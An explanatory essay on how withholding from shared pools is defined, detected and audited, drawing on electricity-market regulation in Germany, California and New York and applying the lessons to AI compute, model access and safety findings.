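# Penalties for withholding compute, model access or safety findings from shared pools

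## What is withholding from a shared pool, and who gains by it?

A shared pool is a stock of some good that several parties contribute to and draw from under common rules. Universities pool computers, hospitals pool kidney patients and their willing donors, and power stations sell into a common market that supplies a whole region's electricity. Withholding means keeping back a good that one could supply at no loss, in order to gain from its absence. It can be a problem in any pool whose members decide what to contribute. In AI, the main goods at issue are compute (the processors that train and run AI models), model access (permission to use or examine a model, from simple queries up to its internal weights) and safety findings (results about a danger, a failure or a safeguard that others could use to prevent harm).

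Most of the vocabulary for withholding comes from electricity markets. For more than twenty years, economists and regulators in those markets have had to work out whether a power station was idle because a turbine had broken or because its owner wanted a higher price.

### Withholding, scarcity, hoarding and free-riding

*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes a pool in its simplest form, with shared computers as the main case. Each member owns a fixed number of identical units and contributes all of them every round, while its own need varies. Suppose three members own one unit each. If one has nothing to run in a given round and the other two each want two units, those two get one and a half each. Members of real pools can usually withhold their units, but contribution is automatic in this model, so members can misstate their needs but cannot withhold units.

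A pool can also run short without anyone withholding. Scarcity means that the members together cannot supply what users want, even when everyone offers all they can without a loss. A cold week or a failed turbine can cause this, and prices may then go very high without anyone having done anything wrong. *Guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2024), which the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) wrote to advise national regulators on the law against energy-market abuse, distinguishes abnormal prices from artificial ones. An abnormal price is far from the usual level, while an artificial price differs from what fair competition would have produced. A real shortage of generation makes a price abnormal but not artificial. A price can also be artificial while staying near its usual level.

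A hoarder claims or reserves more of what is already in the pool than it uses, so that others go without. ACER lists the case of a trader who acquires capacity on a transmission line and then leaves it unused or uses it badly. A research group that books sixty processors for a month and runs jobs on ten would be doing the same to a compute pool. A free-rider draws on the pool but contributes little, because contributing costs money. It would welcome larger contributions from everyone else, whereas a withholder profits only while the good is missing from the pool.

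The words "at no loss" matter because a battery owner who sells a stored unit at noon cannot sell it again at seven in the evening, when it may fetch more. Refusing the noon price can therefore be honest. Writers on electricity differ on whether to call this withholding. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (2024) counts any offer above actual marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) as withholding, and cites with approval the view that a grid needs some withholding of this sort from batteries. ACER counts the forgone evening sale as part of the cost, so by its definition the battery owner has not withheld anything. ACER's usage is better for discussing penalties because it does not treat an honest refusal as grounds for a fine.

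ACER says regulators should treat idle capacity as manipulation only after establishing that the firm was able to influence the price, or the balance of supply and demand, by holding back, and that it had no legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason for doing so. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes withholding as notoriously difficult to prove.

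### Two ways of holding back

An owner can withhold a good physically, by not offering it at any price, or economically, by offering it on terms that nobody is likely to accept. *Order Accepting Proposed Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2016), from the US federal energy regulator, FERC, quotes the New York electricity market's rules on both. Those rules define economic withholding as submitting "unjustifiably high" bids that result in either the plant not running or its bid setting the price for the whole market.

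Physical and economic withholding can have the same effect. A generator whose running cost is 2 a unit might leave ten units out of the auction, or might offer them at 500 when no buyer will pay more than 6. Either way the ten units go unsold, but the owner who asked for 500 can point to a record of having offered everything. An inspector looking for physical withholding can start from the plant's rated capacity, but detecting economic withholding requires knowing what a unit really costs to produce.

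Price is only one of the terms of an offer, and for AI goods it may not be the important one. A developer might open its model to outside examiners on condition that they publish nothing. A lab might circulate a safety finding but remove the details needed to reproduce it. Each would have shared something but might have withheld most of its value.

### Ten missing units

Suppose sellers in a market offer 1,000 units and sell them all at a price of 5 each. One supplier owns 100 of them and withholds 10. Buyers can hardly do without the good and the other sellers have no spare units, so the price rises to 6.

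| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the withholder | 100 × 5 = 500 | 90 × 6 = 540 | +40 |
| Revenue of the other sellers | 900 × 5 = 4,500 | 900 × 6 = 5,400 | +900 |
| Bill of the buyers | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 990 × 6 = 5,940 | +940, for 10 fewer units |

Buyers pay 990 more for the remaining 990 units than they would have at the old price. Their total bill rises by only 940 because they no longer spend 50 on the ten withheld units, which they wanted but did not get. The withholder collects 90 of the extra 990 on the units it still sells, which more than covers the 50 it gave up. The other 900 goes to suppliers that withheld nothing.

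More generally, let Q be the number of units the supplier owns, q the number it keeps back, p the old price, Δ the rise in price and c the cost of supplying a unit. Then withholding pays when

Δ × (Q − q) > q × (p − c).

The left side is the extra income on what the supplier still sells, and the right side is the profit it forgoes on the rest. With the figures above and a cost of zero, the extra income is 90 and the forgone profit is 50, so the supplier gains 40. If each unit costs 2 to supply, the forgone profit falls to 30 and the gain rises to 60.

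*Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (2023) models a large generator that weighs the same gain and loss. The market operator caps bids, so the generator's remaining option is to withhold physically. The paper also considers capacity markets, which pay generators for having plant available. A generator that withholds may lose some of that payment, which adds to its loss and can change its decision.

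Whether withholding is profitable depends heavily on the supplier's size. A supplier with only 20 units that withheld the same ten would gain 10 and lose 50. At zero cost, the break-even size in this example is 60 units, or 6% of the market. But share of the whole market can mislead, because grid bottlenecks limit which suppliers compete with each other, as *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market* (2026) points out. A firm that looks small nationally may be the only one able to serve a city on a winter evening. Regulators call such a supplier pivotal because the others cannot meet demand without it.

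Whether a shortage helps a firm also depends on whether it has more left to sell than it has to buy. If our supplier had sold all 100 units in advance at a fixed price, it would gain nothing from the rise to 6 and would have to buy ten units at the new price to meet its contracts. German generators sell much of their output in advance, so the same German paper also looks for the opposite conduct, which it calls push-in, where a generator runs plant at a loss to lower the price.

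### What the withholder is after

The supplier in the example withholds to raise the value of what it keeps. This works only if there is a price, or something that acts like one, and the supplier has plenty of units left to profit from. Withholding is also a very poor way to hurt rival sellers, since together they earned 900 from it and the supplier earned 40. Buyers bore the loss, although the supplier was not trying to harm them.

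A second motive is to weaken a competitor. This motive matters more in AI pools than in electricity markets, because those who draw on an AI pool are often the contributors' own competitors. Suppose the same 100 units are processors in a free pool that rival labs use. An owner who keeps ten back earns no more on the other ninety, but slows its rivals. The buyers' loss, which was a by-product in the electricity market, can be the whole aim here. Because the gain doesn't appear in the owner's revenue, it is hard to capture with a penalty based on that revenue. Withholding processors is difficult to aim at one rival, since ten missing machines slow everyone in the queue a little, including the owner's allies. Model access is much easier to aim, because a developer can refuse it to one named firm.

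The motive for withholding can be hard to judge from the outside, as one case involving an ordinary supply contract, not a pool, shows. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was the reports that OpenAI, a direct competitor, was buying Windsurf. He also mentioned limited computing resources. An outsider could not tell how much rivalry and scarcity had each influenced the decision.

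In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. SpaceX also makes the competing Grok models, but OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the reason was that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement, which keeps its models in the product with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them and their outputs. This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason, because the new protections address its concern about compliance. It also fits the possibility that OpenAI used the threat of a cutoff to get tighter terms from a rival.

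The third motive is to avoid the consequences of bad news. A safety finding is often about the finder's own product, and publishing it may drive away customers or attract a regulator. A lab that stays silent avoids this even if no rival suffers and nothing has a price. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that sharing can harm the sharer.

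It is unclear how much silence this motive explains. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that companies do a significant fraction of the testing of models for misaligned behaviour internally, and publish it late or never. This may be concealment in some cases, but a backlog would look the same. In the same report, Anthropic researchers published unflattering results about Anthropic's own models.

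### Compute, model access and safety findings

Sharing works differently for compute, model access and safety findings, so they differ in what a contributor gives up and in who is harmed when someone withholds them.

Compute used by one party is unavailable to another. In the Open Science Pool, which serves researchers at US academic institutions, campuses and supercomputing centres each decide how much capacity to contribute and when, and may interrupt a visitor's job at any time, according to OSG's *OSPool*. Much of that capacity would otherwise sit idle. The head of research computing at Montana State University, which was contributing up to 181,000 jobs a day, saw next to no effect on local researchers, according to Goeking (2024) in *"Becoming part of something bigger" motivates campus contributions to the OSPool*. That is about as close to supplying "at no loss" as a real contributor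 gets. A campus that pulls its machines back because its own researchers need them would lose something by sharing them, so it is not withholding. Campuses don't contribute only out of goodwill, since about 80% of member schools do so after winning a federal grant that requires them to share 20% of their computing capacity.

A developer can give many parties access to a model at once, but doing so carries some risk. Each query uses a little compute, but the larger worry is what users might do with the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which looks for security flaws in important software, began in April 2026 by giving roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements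 first. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it considered robust enough for a general release. A developer in this position can truthfully say that supplying everyone would involve some loss, but a developer that only wants to keep a rival out can truthfully say the same thing in much the same words.

Access also comes in degrees. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, each relaxed some of its outer safety filters, but Bowman and colleagues still could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Counting who has access therefore reveals little about how much access they have, a problem common to goods that differ from one another. The problem is larger in scale for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public-private scheme that gives researchers computing, datasets and models. The US National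 Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 28 private-sector contributors to the scheme.

A lab can share a safety finding and still have it. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information of this kind. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: vulnerabilities in models (such as ways round their safeguards), threats from outsiders who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Withholding ten processors leaves a pool ten processors short however many members it has, but withholding a finding deprives every member that could have acted on it. The harm therefore grows with the size of the pool, while the burden of sharing hardly changes.

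Some findings, however, are dangerous to spread. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to fix them, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions material too sensitive for public release. A lab that shares such a method with the other members but does not publish it is not withholding it from the pool.

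## How can deliberate withholding be told apart from real scarcity?

The ability to influence the market is easier to check than ACER's other condition for manipulation, the lack of a legitimate reason. Data on capacity and demand largely show what a firm could do, but not why its plant stood idle. Economists therefore estimate what the owner would have supplied had it not tried to influence the outcome, and study the hours in which actual output falls short of that benchmark.

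### Pivotal suppliers

The simplest test measures how much the market needs each firm, without examining the firm's conduct. Pappelbaum explains in *Marktmacht großer Stromerzeuger deutlich gestiegen* (2026) that the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, uses the Residual Supply Index to check whether a firm was pivotal in each hour. The index is the capacity of all the other suppliers divided by demand. A firm is pivotal when its index falls below 1, because the other suppliers could not meet demand without it.

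Suppose demand in one hour is 70 gigawatts (GW) and all suppliers together, including imports, can provide 80 GW. A firm with 15 GW is pivotal because the others can provide only 65 GW, which gives an index of 0.93 (65 divided by 70). The others could meet demand without a firm that has 8 GW, since they can provide 72 GW, an index of 1.03. If other companies then close 5 GW of old plants, the firm with 8 GW also becomes pivotal, with an index of 0.96, even though it has changed nothing itself.

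Something like this happened in Germany after reserve plants left the market in early 2024. Parliament had brought them back in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The *Marktmachtbericht 2024/25*, published in February 2026 by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, covers May 2024 to April 2025. The authority treats a firm as probably dominant if it is pivotal, meaning that demand cannot be met without it, in more than 5% of the hours in a year (438 hours). RWE, the largest producer, was clearly above this threshold, LEAG was also above it, and EnBW was close but below. A year earlier, only RWE had exceeded it, according to the energy research firm Enerdata.

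Market shares are a poor guide to this kind of change. The five largest companies together hold 55% of conventional generation, according to the *Monitoring Report 2025* (2025) by the German energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) and the Bundeskartellamt. In the report, Bundeskartellamt president Andreas Mundt warns that this share does not reflect the power the companies have gained from plant closures. New plants will not necessarily take that power away. In November 2026, RWE and LEAG won ten of the eleven contracts in a tender for new gas plants, according to *Marktmacht am Strommarkt* (Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that members of the German parliament put to the government.

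German competition law forbids a dominant generator to hold back capacity to raise the price. But the 5% threshold creates only a presumption of dominance, which the authority would have to confirm in an individual case, and being indispensable is not an offence. The test shows which firms have the opportunity to withhold. Cezanne and colleagues add that a firm can forecast the hours when it will be indispensable fairly accurately at least a day ahead, which would give it time to schedule maintenance as a pretext for withholding capacity.

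The test can also miss a supplier that is never pivotal but can raise the price by withdrawing a cheap plant when its replacement costs more to run.

### Output missing at a competitive price

Wholesale electricity in California cost nearly 500% more in the summer of 2000 than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. To estimate how much of the increase scarcity could explain, Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, simulated the price that competition would have produced given gas prices, demand, imports from other states and the cost of emission permits. This benchmark price equals the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, so it rises when gas is expensive or the weather is hot. In June, July and August, actual prices were still far above the benchmark, and Joskow and Kahn tentatively attributed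 the difference to market power and related market imperfections.

A price gap of this kind is weak evidence of withholding. Margins can widen either because firms compete less or because customers respond less to price, as Puller pointed out in a later study of the same crisis, cited in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*. Joskow and Kahn therefore also looked at quantities in the most expensive hours. They found an "output gap", meaning electricity that generators could have sold profitably even at the competitive price but that never reached the market.

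Suppose the competitive price is 90 and the actual price is 140. A plant with a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW) and a running cost of 60 should be producing at full output. If it produces 350 MW, the output gap is 150 MW. A second plant, with a running cost of 110, is idle. It would make money at 140 but lose money at the competitive price of 90, so it adds nothing to the gap. Measuring at the competitive price makes the test conservative, since it excludes plants that became profitable only because the price was too high.

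An output gap also includes any capacity that was idle for legitimate reasons the benchmark leaves out. The California gap looks more suspicious because Joskow and Kahn found no significant evidence of withholding by one supplier that had apparently sold most of its output in advance, and so had little to gain from a high price. This is only one case, but it suggests a better test. If generators withhold on purpose, their plants should be idle mainly when their owners stand to profit.

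### Do idle hours follow profit?

In *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025) ran that test on 40 German power units burning lignite, hard coal or gas, using hourly data from 2019 to 2024. They left out plants that also supply heat, because the electricity market alone cannot explain when those run. They also dropped every hour for which an owner had reported the unit unavailable.

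Xu and colleagues first estimated how each unit would have run as a price-taker, meaning that its owner treated the market price as given. They used a computer model to search for the most profitable schedule over five weeks at a time, given the actual hourly prices, the costs of fuel, carbon permits and starting the plant, and the lowest output at which it can run. Start-up costs matter because it can be worth running at a small loss overnight to avoid a cold start in the morning. Since the true costs are uncertain, they ran the model 1,000 times with varied assumptions and kept only the hours in which at least 95% of the runs agreed on whether the unit should be on or off.

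The units behaved as the model predicted 82.5% of the time. In 8.0% of the hours, a unit was off when the model predicted it would be on, and in 9.5% it was on when the model predicted it would be off. These mismatches include any errors in the model, so they don't measure abuse.

Next came the motive. For each unit and hour, Xu and colleagues estimated the net profit from withholding one megawatt:

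net profit = δ × (G − H) − (p − c)

Here δ is the rise in the market price when one megawatt disappears, G is the company's total output in that hour, H is the amount it has already sold forward at a fixed price, p is the market price and c is the unit's running cost. The difference p − c is the margin the company gives up on the missing megawatt. The trade-off is the same as in the example of the ten missing units, except that a higher price benefits only the output the company has not already sold.

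Companies do not publish their hourly forward positions, so Xu and colleagues assumed that each company had sold forward its average output for the month, with separate averages for peak and off-peak hours. A company would then gain from a high price in any hour when it produced more than this average. The assumption is crude but has some support, since RWE told investors in 2020 that it had already sold more than 90% of its thermal output for 2020 to 2023. On these estimates, withholding would have been profitable in 18% of unit-hours.

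Finally they tested whether the two estimates move together. Among hours in which a unit should have been running, each extra euro of net profit per megawatt raised the odds that it was off by about 1%. The paper's abstract describes this as a 1% higher probability, but the figure applies to the odds, meaning the chance that the unit is off divided by the chance that it is on. The difference is easiest to see in the predictions that Xu and colleagues give for four situations:

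| Price rise per MW withheld (€/MWh) | Output exposed to the market price (MW) | Margin forgone (€) | Net profit (€ per MW) | Predicted chance that the unit is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 800 | 100 | −94 | 11% |
| 0.008 | 800 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 800 | 1 | 31 | 30% |
| 0.04 | 4,900 | 1 | 195 | 70% |

The last row describes a very rare hour, in which a large company has a great deal of unsold output and the price is extremely sensitive to supply. The first row is more important. A company that withheld in that hour would lose 94 euros per megawatt, yet the model still predicts that 11% of units would be off. Many idle hours evidently have nothing to do with profit from a higher price. Including net profit also improves the model's fit by only about 3% on the paper's measure. The pattern is visible over some 728,000 unit-hours, but it is not enough to show that a company withheld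 in any particular one.

The pattern may not show intent. Random faults cannot produce it, because a boiler's chance of breaking down does not depend on whether its owner has unsold output, but errors in the estimated costs might. The net profit from withholding is higher when the margin is thin, which is also when a small error in estimated costs would make an honest price-taker look like a withholder. Discarding the hours in which the 1,000 runs disagree reduces this problem but may not remove it, since the runs vary only three of the inputs.

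The follow-up by Xu and Stiewe, *Competitive effects of transmission constraints*, is harder to explain in this way. It covers 25 units from 2022 to 2024 and measures how much more electricity Germany could still have imported in each hour. When this headroom was scarce, losing another gigawatt raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15%. To separate cause from effect, Xu and Stiewe used changes in headroom caused by wind, sunshine and demand in neighbouring countries, which German generators do not control. Scarcer imports should raise the German price and widen margins, so a price-taker with misjudged costs should be idle less often in those hours, while a withholder has fewer competitors to replace the output it holds back.

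Grid operators sometimes order a plant to reduce its output because a line is overloaded, and Xu and colleagues had no data on such orders in the original study. In the follow-up, Xu and Stiewe removed these orders for the 15 units they could match and assumed that the other ten had received none. They still found that in 8% of unit-hours, a unit was off when it should have been on.

Another weakness is that Xu and colleagues accepted every reported outage, which makes their estimates too low because they could not detect an owner who withheld by inventing a fault. They cite earlier research that found signs of this in Germany. Even by their lower bound, withholding by the 40 units would have raised the price by 4 euros per megawatt-hour on average, and by as much as 160.

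The estimated response to profit was weakest in 2022, at the height of the gas crisis. Xu and colleagues suspect that companies were being careful because regulators were watching closely. But a weak response to each euro of potential profit can still produce large gains when potential profits are high. *Stromkonzerne nutzten ihre Marktmacht in Gaspreiskrise* (2026), from the German economic research institute ifo Institut, estimates that the five largest producers earned an extra €10.7 billion to €20.5 billion through market power from September 2021 to the end of 2022. The upper estimate is nearly double the lower one, which would make it difficult to set a fine.

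### Five expensive days

German authorities have investigated suspected withholding by starting with particular hours and plants. In November and December 2024, Germany had two spells of very little wind or sun. The price in the day-ahead auction, where most short-term electricity is traded, peaked at €936 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of about €79 for the year. Some commentators asked whether generators had held capacity back.

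Bundeskartellamt and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025) covers 5 to 7 November and 11 and 12 December. The Bundeskartellamt checked whether the plants that the five largest producers had reported as available ran, and whether those reported as unavailable really were. It did not need to examine running costs closely, because the price was far above the costs of nearly every plant.

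Almost all the capacity that the five companies had reported as available was running. On average, they left about 170 MW unused between 5pm and 7pm on 6 November and about 410 MW between 4pm and 6pm on 12 December. Even the larger figure is less than the output of one big coal unit. Most of the unused capacity was storage or flexible plant with very high running costs, whose owners focus more on the later same-day market. Prices in that market were much lower on the afternoon of 12 December. The authorities found no evidence of abuse, although the Bundesnetzagentur was still looking into some questions.

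The shortage looked suspicious at first because the public data available soon after the event overstated how much capacity was idle. Commentators had overlooked electricity that plants fed into industrial, railway and local grids, which the Bundesnetzagentur puts at 11 to 12 GW. The European grid operators' website also understated generation. Biomass, hydropower and some smaller categories had a combined nominal capacity of about 29 GW, but had never delivered more than about 18 GW to the market.

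Even the official figures depend heavily on what they include. For the most expensive hour of 6 November, the Bundesnetzagentur estimated that about 4.5 GW of capacity was left in the whole market, more than 25 times the 170 MW for five companies. The 4.5 GW is based on the plants' registered capacity, minus known restrictions, while the 170 MW comes from the plants' own operating schedules. Neither figure is wrong, but treating the 4.5 GW as a measure of withholding by the big producers would be badly misleading.

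The inquiry and the study by Xu and colleagues can both be right. Five days of data on 40 units would give at most 4,800 unit-hours, far too few to detect a 1% shift in the odds per euro. An inspector with plant records can find out why a particular unit stood idle, which a regression can't show. If the big producers behaved properly on five days of national attention, that is weak evidence of how they behaved on the other 2,000 or so days in the study.

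The most expensive hours may also be the wrong ones to check for withholding. At a price of €936, a plant with a running cost of €100 forgoes €836 for every megawatt-hour it withholds. To break even, a company with 4,900 MW exposed to the market price would need each missing megawatt to raise the price by about €0.17, roughly four times the steepest value in the table above. Supply may have been that tight in November 2024, so this calculation does not rule out withholding then. But withholding can be more profitable on a fairly ordinary evening, because the forgone margin is small and nobody is investigating.

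The two also differ in what they count as withholding. The Bundesnetzagentur found that some bids in the expensive hours were above running costs, but did not treat this as a breach, because plants need scarce hours to recover their investment costs. German competition law bans withholding only by dominant firms, while Xu and colleagues studied 15 companies of various sizes. Both leave some doubt about reported outages. The authorities checked whether the companies' explanations were plausible, but conceded that they could not verify every case with certainty.

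### What detection needs

A statistical test like that of Xu and colleagues needs a known capacity, known costs, a price and many repetitions. Electricity offers all of them, though not perfectly. Cezanne and colleagues point out that German companies bid for their plants as a group, so that outsiders cannot see which plant they offered at what price. Spain, Portugal and several US markets publish their auction data afterwards. The goods in AI pools lack more than this:

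| | Electricity | Compute | Model access | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Registered, with some errors | Countable, if owners allow it | No fixed quantity | Unknown to outsiders |
| Cost of supplying | Mostly fuel and carbon permits | Mostly the owner's own need for the machines | Mostly the risk of misuse | Reputation, legal exposure, risk of spreading a danger |
| Price | Set every hour | None in a free pool | Exists for ordinary queries, rarely for deeper access | None |
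| Repetitions | Thousands a year | Thousands a year | Few | Usually one for each finding |

The pivotal test applies most easily to compute. A pool can count processors and record every hour in which a member withdraws them, so it could use the test almost unchanged to check whether the remaining machines would have been enough for the jobs in the queue. The German experience suggests counting the capacity members have delivered in the past rather than the capacity they nominally own.

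Estimating honest supply is harder. Fuel prices are public, but a laboratory's own need for its processors is not, and it can create that need by starting a job of little value. A free pool also has no prices to use in calculating a motive. It might instead test whether a member withdraws its machines more often when a competitor is waiting for them than when an ally is, at similar levels of the member's own workload. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real pool. Like the German study, the test would need a large number of withdrawals to show anything, and it could show a tendency but not the reason for any single withdrawal.

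For model access, the main obstacle is that there are too few decisions to compare. Anthropic cut off Windsurf once, and OpenAI gave Cursor notice once. A regression can't separate rivalry from scarcity or caution in a single event, and the next refusal will involve a different model and customer. A weaker form of the pivotal test still applies, which is to ask whether other developers offer a model that would serve the customer as well. It is weaker because models aren't exact substitutes in the way that megawatts from different power plants are. Two models may be interchangeable for writing code but not for a study of one model's internal workings.

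Outsiders do not know what safety findings a laboratory has. The German authorities began with a list of power plants and asked why some were not running. Nobody has a similar list of laboratories' discoveries, so investigators would first have to learn that an unpublished finding exists. Even a complete record of what a laboratory has shared would not show whether it had anything else to share.

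## How is a decision to withdraw audited?

To find out why a particular plant closed, an auditor can ask the owner and compare the answer with the owner's records. New York's electricity rules set out a procedure for this.

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the state's grid operator, runs a capacity market, which pays power plants for being available. Closing one plant can raise the payments to its owner's other plants. In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NYISO to deal with owners who might retire or mothball a plant early, or de-rate it (declare that it can supply less than before), to raise those payments. Later that year FERC approved the audit NYISO designed in response.

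### What the auditor asks

NYISO's *Audit, Review, and Penalties for Physical Withholding to Increase Market-Clearing Prices* (2024) contains the current rules, which apply in zones where NYISO has special controls on market power, such as New York City. NYISO may, but does not have to, open an audit if it could reasonably expect a withdrawal to affect the price in at least one capacity auction.

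A penalty requires a larger effect, with the withdrawal raising the price by at least 5% and at least $0.50 per kilowatt of capacity per month. In *MMU Comments on the 2025 Q3 Short Term Assessment of Reliability (STAR)*, the market's independent monitors, Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia (2025), projected a price of about $7 for New York City in summer 2026. At that price, 5% is only 35 cents, so the price would have to rise by about 7% to meet the 50-cent minimum.

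The auditor then asks whether the withdrawal has a legitimate economic justification or is an effort to move prices. The cost of complying with regulations can count as a justification. The rules are most specific about evidence where a plant has broken down and its owner decides not to repair it, and NYISO can apply the same criteria to other withdrawals. The auditor asks whether the owner could reasonably expect to recover the cost of the repair over the plant's remaining life, including a return on capital that reflects the risk. The evidence may include:

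- past revenue and maintenance costs
- the length and cost of the repair, including any spending that environmental, safety or reliability rules require
- expected revenue and running costs after the repair
- what the owner would gain by using the site for something else

An auditor's conclusion can depend on a single debatable number, such as the return investors require or the resale value of the site. Suppose a repair costs $40 million, after which the plant would earn $8 million a year above its running costs for eight years. If investors require a return of 8%, those earnings are worth about $46 million today, so the repair gains the owner $6 million. If they require 14%, the earnings are worth about $37 million and the repair loses money. Even at 8%, an owner who could sell the site for $10 million would do better to close the plant.

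The auditor ignores any gain to the owner's other plants, so in practice the test is whether an owner with no other plants would have closed this one. Suppose the owner has another 1,000 megawatts in the zone, and the closure raises the capacity price by $1 per kilowatt-month. Those plants would earn an extra $12 million a year, more than the repaired plant would have made. That gain cannot justify the closure, because NYISO accepts only economic reasons and doesn't count the effect on prices as one.

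### When the auditor decides

NYISO judges an owner's decision to close a plant on the information available to the owner on or before the date of the decision. If a competitor's plant burns down three months later and prices double, that does not turn the closure into withholding. The owner also cannot defend the closure with bad news that arrived after the decision.

An owner also needs the auditor's ruling before it dismantles anything, so it can request one at least 90 days before the planned closure. NYISO must then answer at least 60 days before the closure, provided it has received all the data it needs. The owner can rely on the ruling only if it closes the plant no more than five days before or ten days after the planned date. FERC's *Order on Compliance* (2019) defends this short window by arguing that a review is less effective when its data are far removed from the actual closure.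 Without a time limit, an owner could also obtain clearance in a bad year and save it for a year when closing would push up prices.

Some owners commit themselves to closing long before the closing date. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, may have to order fuel well in advance. If NYISO agrees that such a step cannot practicably be reversed, the owner can get its ruling 60 days before that step instead. *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2018), by Potomac Economics, the firm that monitors NYISO's markets, explains that the rule says "practicably" because a nuclear plant can postpone refuelling, but would lose a great deal of revenue without saving much cost. Putting off major maintenance might also qualify if the sums were large relative to the plant's finances. FERC left NYISO to decide case by case.

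A plant is exempt from the audit if NYISO confirms that it suffered a catastrophic failure, so its owner doesn't have to prove that it isn't worth rebuilding. NYISO's *Generator Outages and Generator Obligations* (2021) requires an owner who wants an answer by the 160th day of the outage to apply with supporting data by the 120th. An owner can sometimes avoid the audit by starting repairs, but NYISO can still audit an owner who stops the repairs or delays them unreasonably. Xu and colleagues had no comparable check on the outages that German owners reported.

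### Second-guessing the owner

Generating companies objected in 2008 that NYISO would substitute its judgement for theirs. The trade association Independent Power Producers of New York (IPPNY) argued that NYISO could accuse an owner of withholding when the two merely disagreed about costs. Astoria, a generating company, gave the example of an owner who thinks it costs $9 to keep a unit of capacity available, when NYISO thinks it costs $7 and the market pays $8. The owner would expect to lose $1 a unit by staying open, but NYISO would treat closing as withholding.

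NRG, another generator, pointed out that New York City has few sites for new power stations. To build a better plant, a company may have to demolish an old one that still makes money.

FERC replied that owners could have their decisions evaluated before closing a plant, and that a proposal to close could not by itself incur a penalty. It saw little reason to expect NYISO to object to replacing an old plant with a more efficient one, and the current rules let an auditor count rebuilding on the site as a benefit. FERC accepted that economic assessments may differ, but said owners could take disagreements to dispute resolution and ultimately to FERC.

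An advance ruling helps only if it arrives early enough. In 2017 Entergy, which was closing the Indian Point nuclear plant, asked FERC to confirm a deadline for NYISO's review. FERC rejected Entergy's deadline but agreed that owners could not plan properly without one, and told NYISO to propose a timetable. NYISO offered to rule 30 days before closure. *Protest of Independent Power Producers of New York, Inc* (2018) objected that this would hold a generator "hostage" until the last month. If a labour contract required 90 days' notice, for instance, the owner would have to notify its staff before knowing whether closing would incur a penalty.

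FERC moved the ruling to 60 days before closure, which is still too late for the owner in IPPNY's example. Such an owner might argue that giving notice is practically irreversible, because NYISO had accepted that a significant financial consequence could be enough to make a step irreversible.

Early rulings reduce the owner's uncertainty, but they do not improve the auditor's estimates. In the repair example, if the owner needed a 14% return and honestly thought closure was necessary, an auditor who assumed 8% would still reject it. It would be fairer to check whether the owner's figure was within a reasonable range than whether it matched the auditor's best guess. The New York rules allow this, because their test is what the owner could "reasonably" expect to recover.

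### Good reasons and convenient timing

Under ACER's European guidance, the assessment also depends on whether the owner had a legitimate reason, such as force majeure (events beyond the owner's control), a local grid bottleneck, or the chance to earn more in another market. To check a claim that a plant was unavailable, ACER suggests comparing the owner's conduct with what a competitive firm would have done, which is close to New York's test.

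New York is more lenient about disasters. It drops the audit once NYISO has confirmed a catastrophic failure, while ACER leaves regulators to assess whether force majeure justifies the withholding. ACER is also stricter about intent, saying that withholding with intent to manipulate can count as attempted manipulation. It reads EU law as requiring a firm whose trades have fixed an artificial price to prove that its reasons were legitimate. In New York, NYISO must first find that the owner withheld, but the owner then keeps paying until it can show a justification.

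NYISO's rules treat a closure as either justified or an effort to move prices, though it can be both. The closure of Brayton Point, a coal-fired plant in Massachusetts, shows how hard it is to determine which applies. Pillard (2018) recounts the case in *Utility Workers Union of America Local 464 v. FERC*, a federal appeals court ruling. The owners announced the closure shortly before New England's capacity auction of February 2014, too late for new suppliers to enter. The price rose sharply, which benefited the owners' other plants. A union and its president, as electricity customers, offered evidence that Brayton Point could have kept running at a profit. FERC's four commissioners split two to two on whether to approve the auction results, which took effect automatically. FERC later said it saw no evidence that the closure was improper.

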